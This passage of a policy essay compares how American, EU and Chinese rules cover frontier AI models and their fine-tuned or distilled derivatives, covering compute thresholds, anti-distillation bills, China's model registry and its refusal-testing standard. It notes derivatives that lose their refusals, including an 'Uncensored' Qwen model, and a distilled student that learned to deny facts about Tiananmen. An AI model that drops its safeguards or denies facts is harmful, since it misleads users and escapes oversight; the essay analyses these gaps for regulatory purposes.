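The American threshold can miss leading models as well as derivatives. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 requires a report for models it defines as frontier models but wouldn't require one for those below the threshold, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway.

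Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models exceed the threshold, and regulators have to depend on the developer's own count.

Better training methods make the problem worse each year. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves annually, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with 2.5 × 10²⁵. A fixed threshold then covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official must consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but can only raise it. Raising it could keep ordinary models from being covered, but would not help with capable models that stay below it.

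The EU is better prepared for this. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission has to adjust it when technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. That could in principle include a very capable derivative, but somebody would first have to notice it.

### Laws against copying

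American policymakers have paid more attention to distillation as a form of foreign copying. Two bills in Congress, H.R. 8283 and S. 5252, and a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, target foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported. These measures protect the owner of the teacher model and the country's technical lead.

The measures apply regardless of whether the student model is safe. They would target a Chinese company that copied Claude without permission and preserved all its refusals, but not an American company that distilled a model with permission and lost all its refusals. The measures could slightly weaken oversight if they make developers more secretive about where their training data came from, because evaluators need that information to know which inherited behaviours to look for.

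### China's registry

China has come closest to a working register of who runs which model. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company can use a lighter procedure and register with a local office. The regulator publishes both lists, which contained 302 filed services and 105 registered apps by the end of 2024.

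An app must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Most uploaders to Hugging Face don't name a parent model, so even this simple rule would give investigators a much better start.

Companies have to test refusals before they file. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse. On another 300 harmless questions, it may refuse no more than 5%. The sample size of 300 is close to the 320 prompts needed to detect a moderate loss of refusals, and the second test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Companies that build on another developer's foundation model must also choose one already on file.

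Much of this system exists to control political speech, and models elsewhere should answer many of the questions it requires models to refuse. Conmy's experiment, in which a student model learned from a Chinese teacher model to deny facts about Tiananmen, shows one possible result of such rules. But the administrative parts don't depend on the censorship. Another government could require a filing number, a named parent model and a refusal test with a different list of questions.

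The registry covers only services offered to the public in China, so a company's internal tools don't appear on it. It also doesn't track model weights used abroad. When Harvey downloads Kimi K3 and trains Tenet from it, the Chinese system doesn't require anyone to test Tenet.

### Model, company or use

These laws decide who has duties by looking at the model, the company or the use.

| Duties depend on | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
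|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training computation | Very large new models, whoever makes them | Nearly all derivatives, and efficient frontier models | Low, since few developers are affected |
| The company's revenue or spending | A big lab's whole range, including its cheap models, if there is no compute line | Start-ups, anonymous uploaders and most customers that fine-tune | Moderate, since big labs would have to report on minor models |
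| The use | Any model in a listed job, even a small private one | Unlisted jobs, and criminals who download the weights | High, since regulators have to supervise many ordinary businesses |

The American laws apply a company-size test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so the size test can only reduce the number of developers with the fullest duties. If legislators used size instead of compute, the laws would cover every Claude and GPT model, including Haiku and Luna, which would fix most of the problem that Kaplan's figures reveal. The developers already test these models, so the added cost would be modest. But a size test wouldn't cover a company like Harvey unless it spent something like the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion on AI development.

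Only rules about use apply to the small private models that companies adopt to cut costs. These rules are also the hardest to enforce, because a regulator has no list of the models and would have to inspect the companies that run them.

Regulators have good reason to leave small modifiers alone. People add around 200 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day, and most will have almost no users. If a regulator spent one hour on each, it would need 25 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, for this one model family. The Commission chose its high threshold so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

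The burden would fall hardest on the cheapest specialized models. Suppose compliance costs $10,000 per model, spread over 12 months. The ticket sorter's break-even volume against a $5 rented model would rise only from 1.73 to 1.9 billion tokens a month. For one of 20 adapters that cost $10,000 each to build, it would rise from about 200 to 370 million. Some companies would respond by renting a cheap model instead, which might improve oversight because the vendor could monitor the traffic. Others would fine-tune a model anyway without disclosing it.

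This argument is much stronger against paperwork than against testing. Documenting 100,000 harmless support tickets wouldn't show that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but testing it with 320 prompts might. A duty to repeat such a test after fine-tuning, limited to models that answer the public directly, would exempt Intercom's summarizer and nearly all hobbyists. It would also do nothing about the popular "Uncensored" Qwen derivative, because a test would only confirm what the label already indicates.
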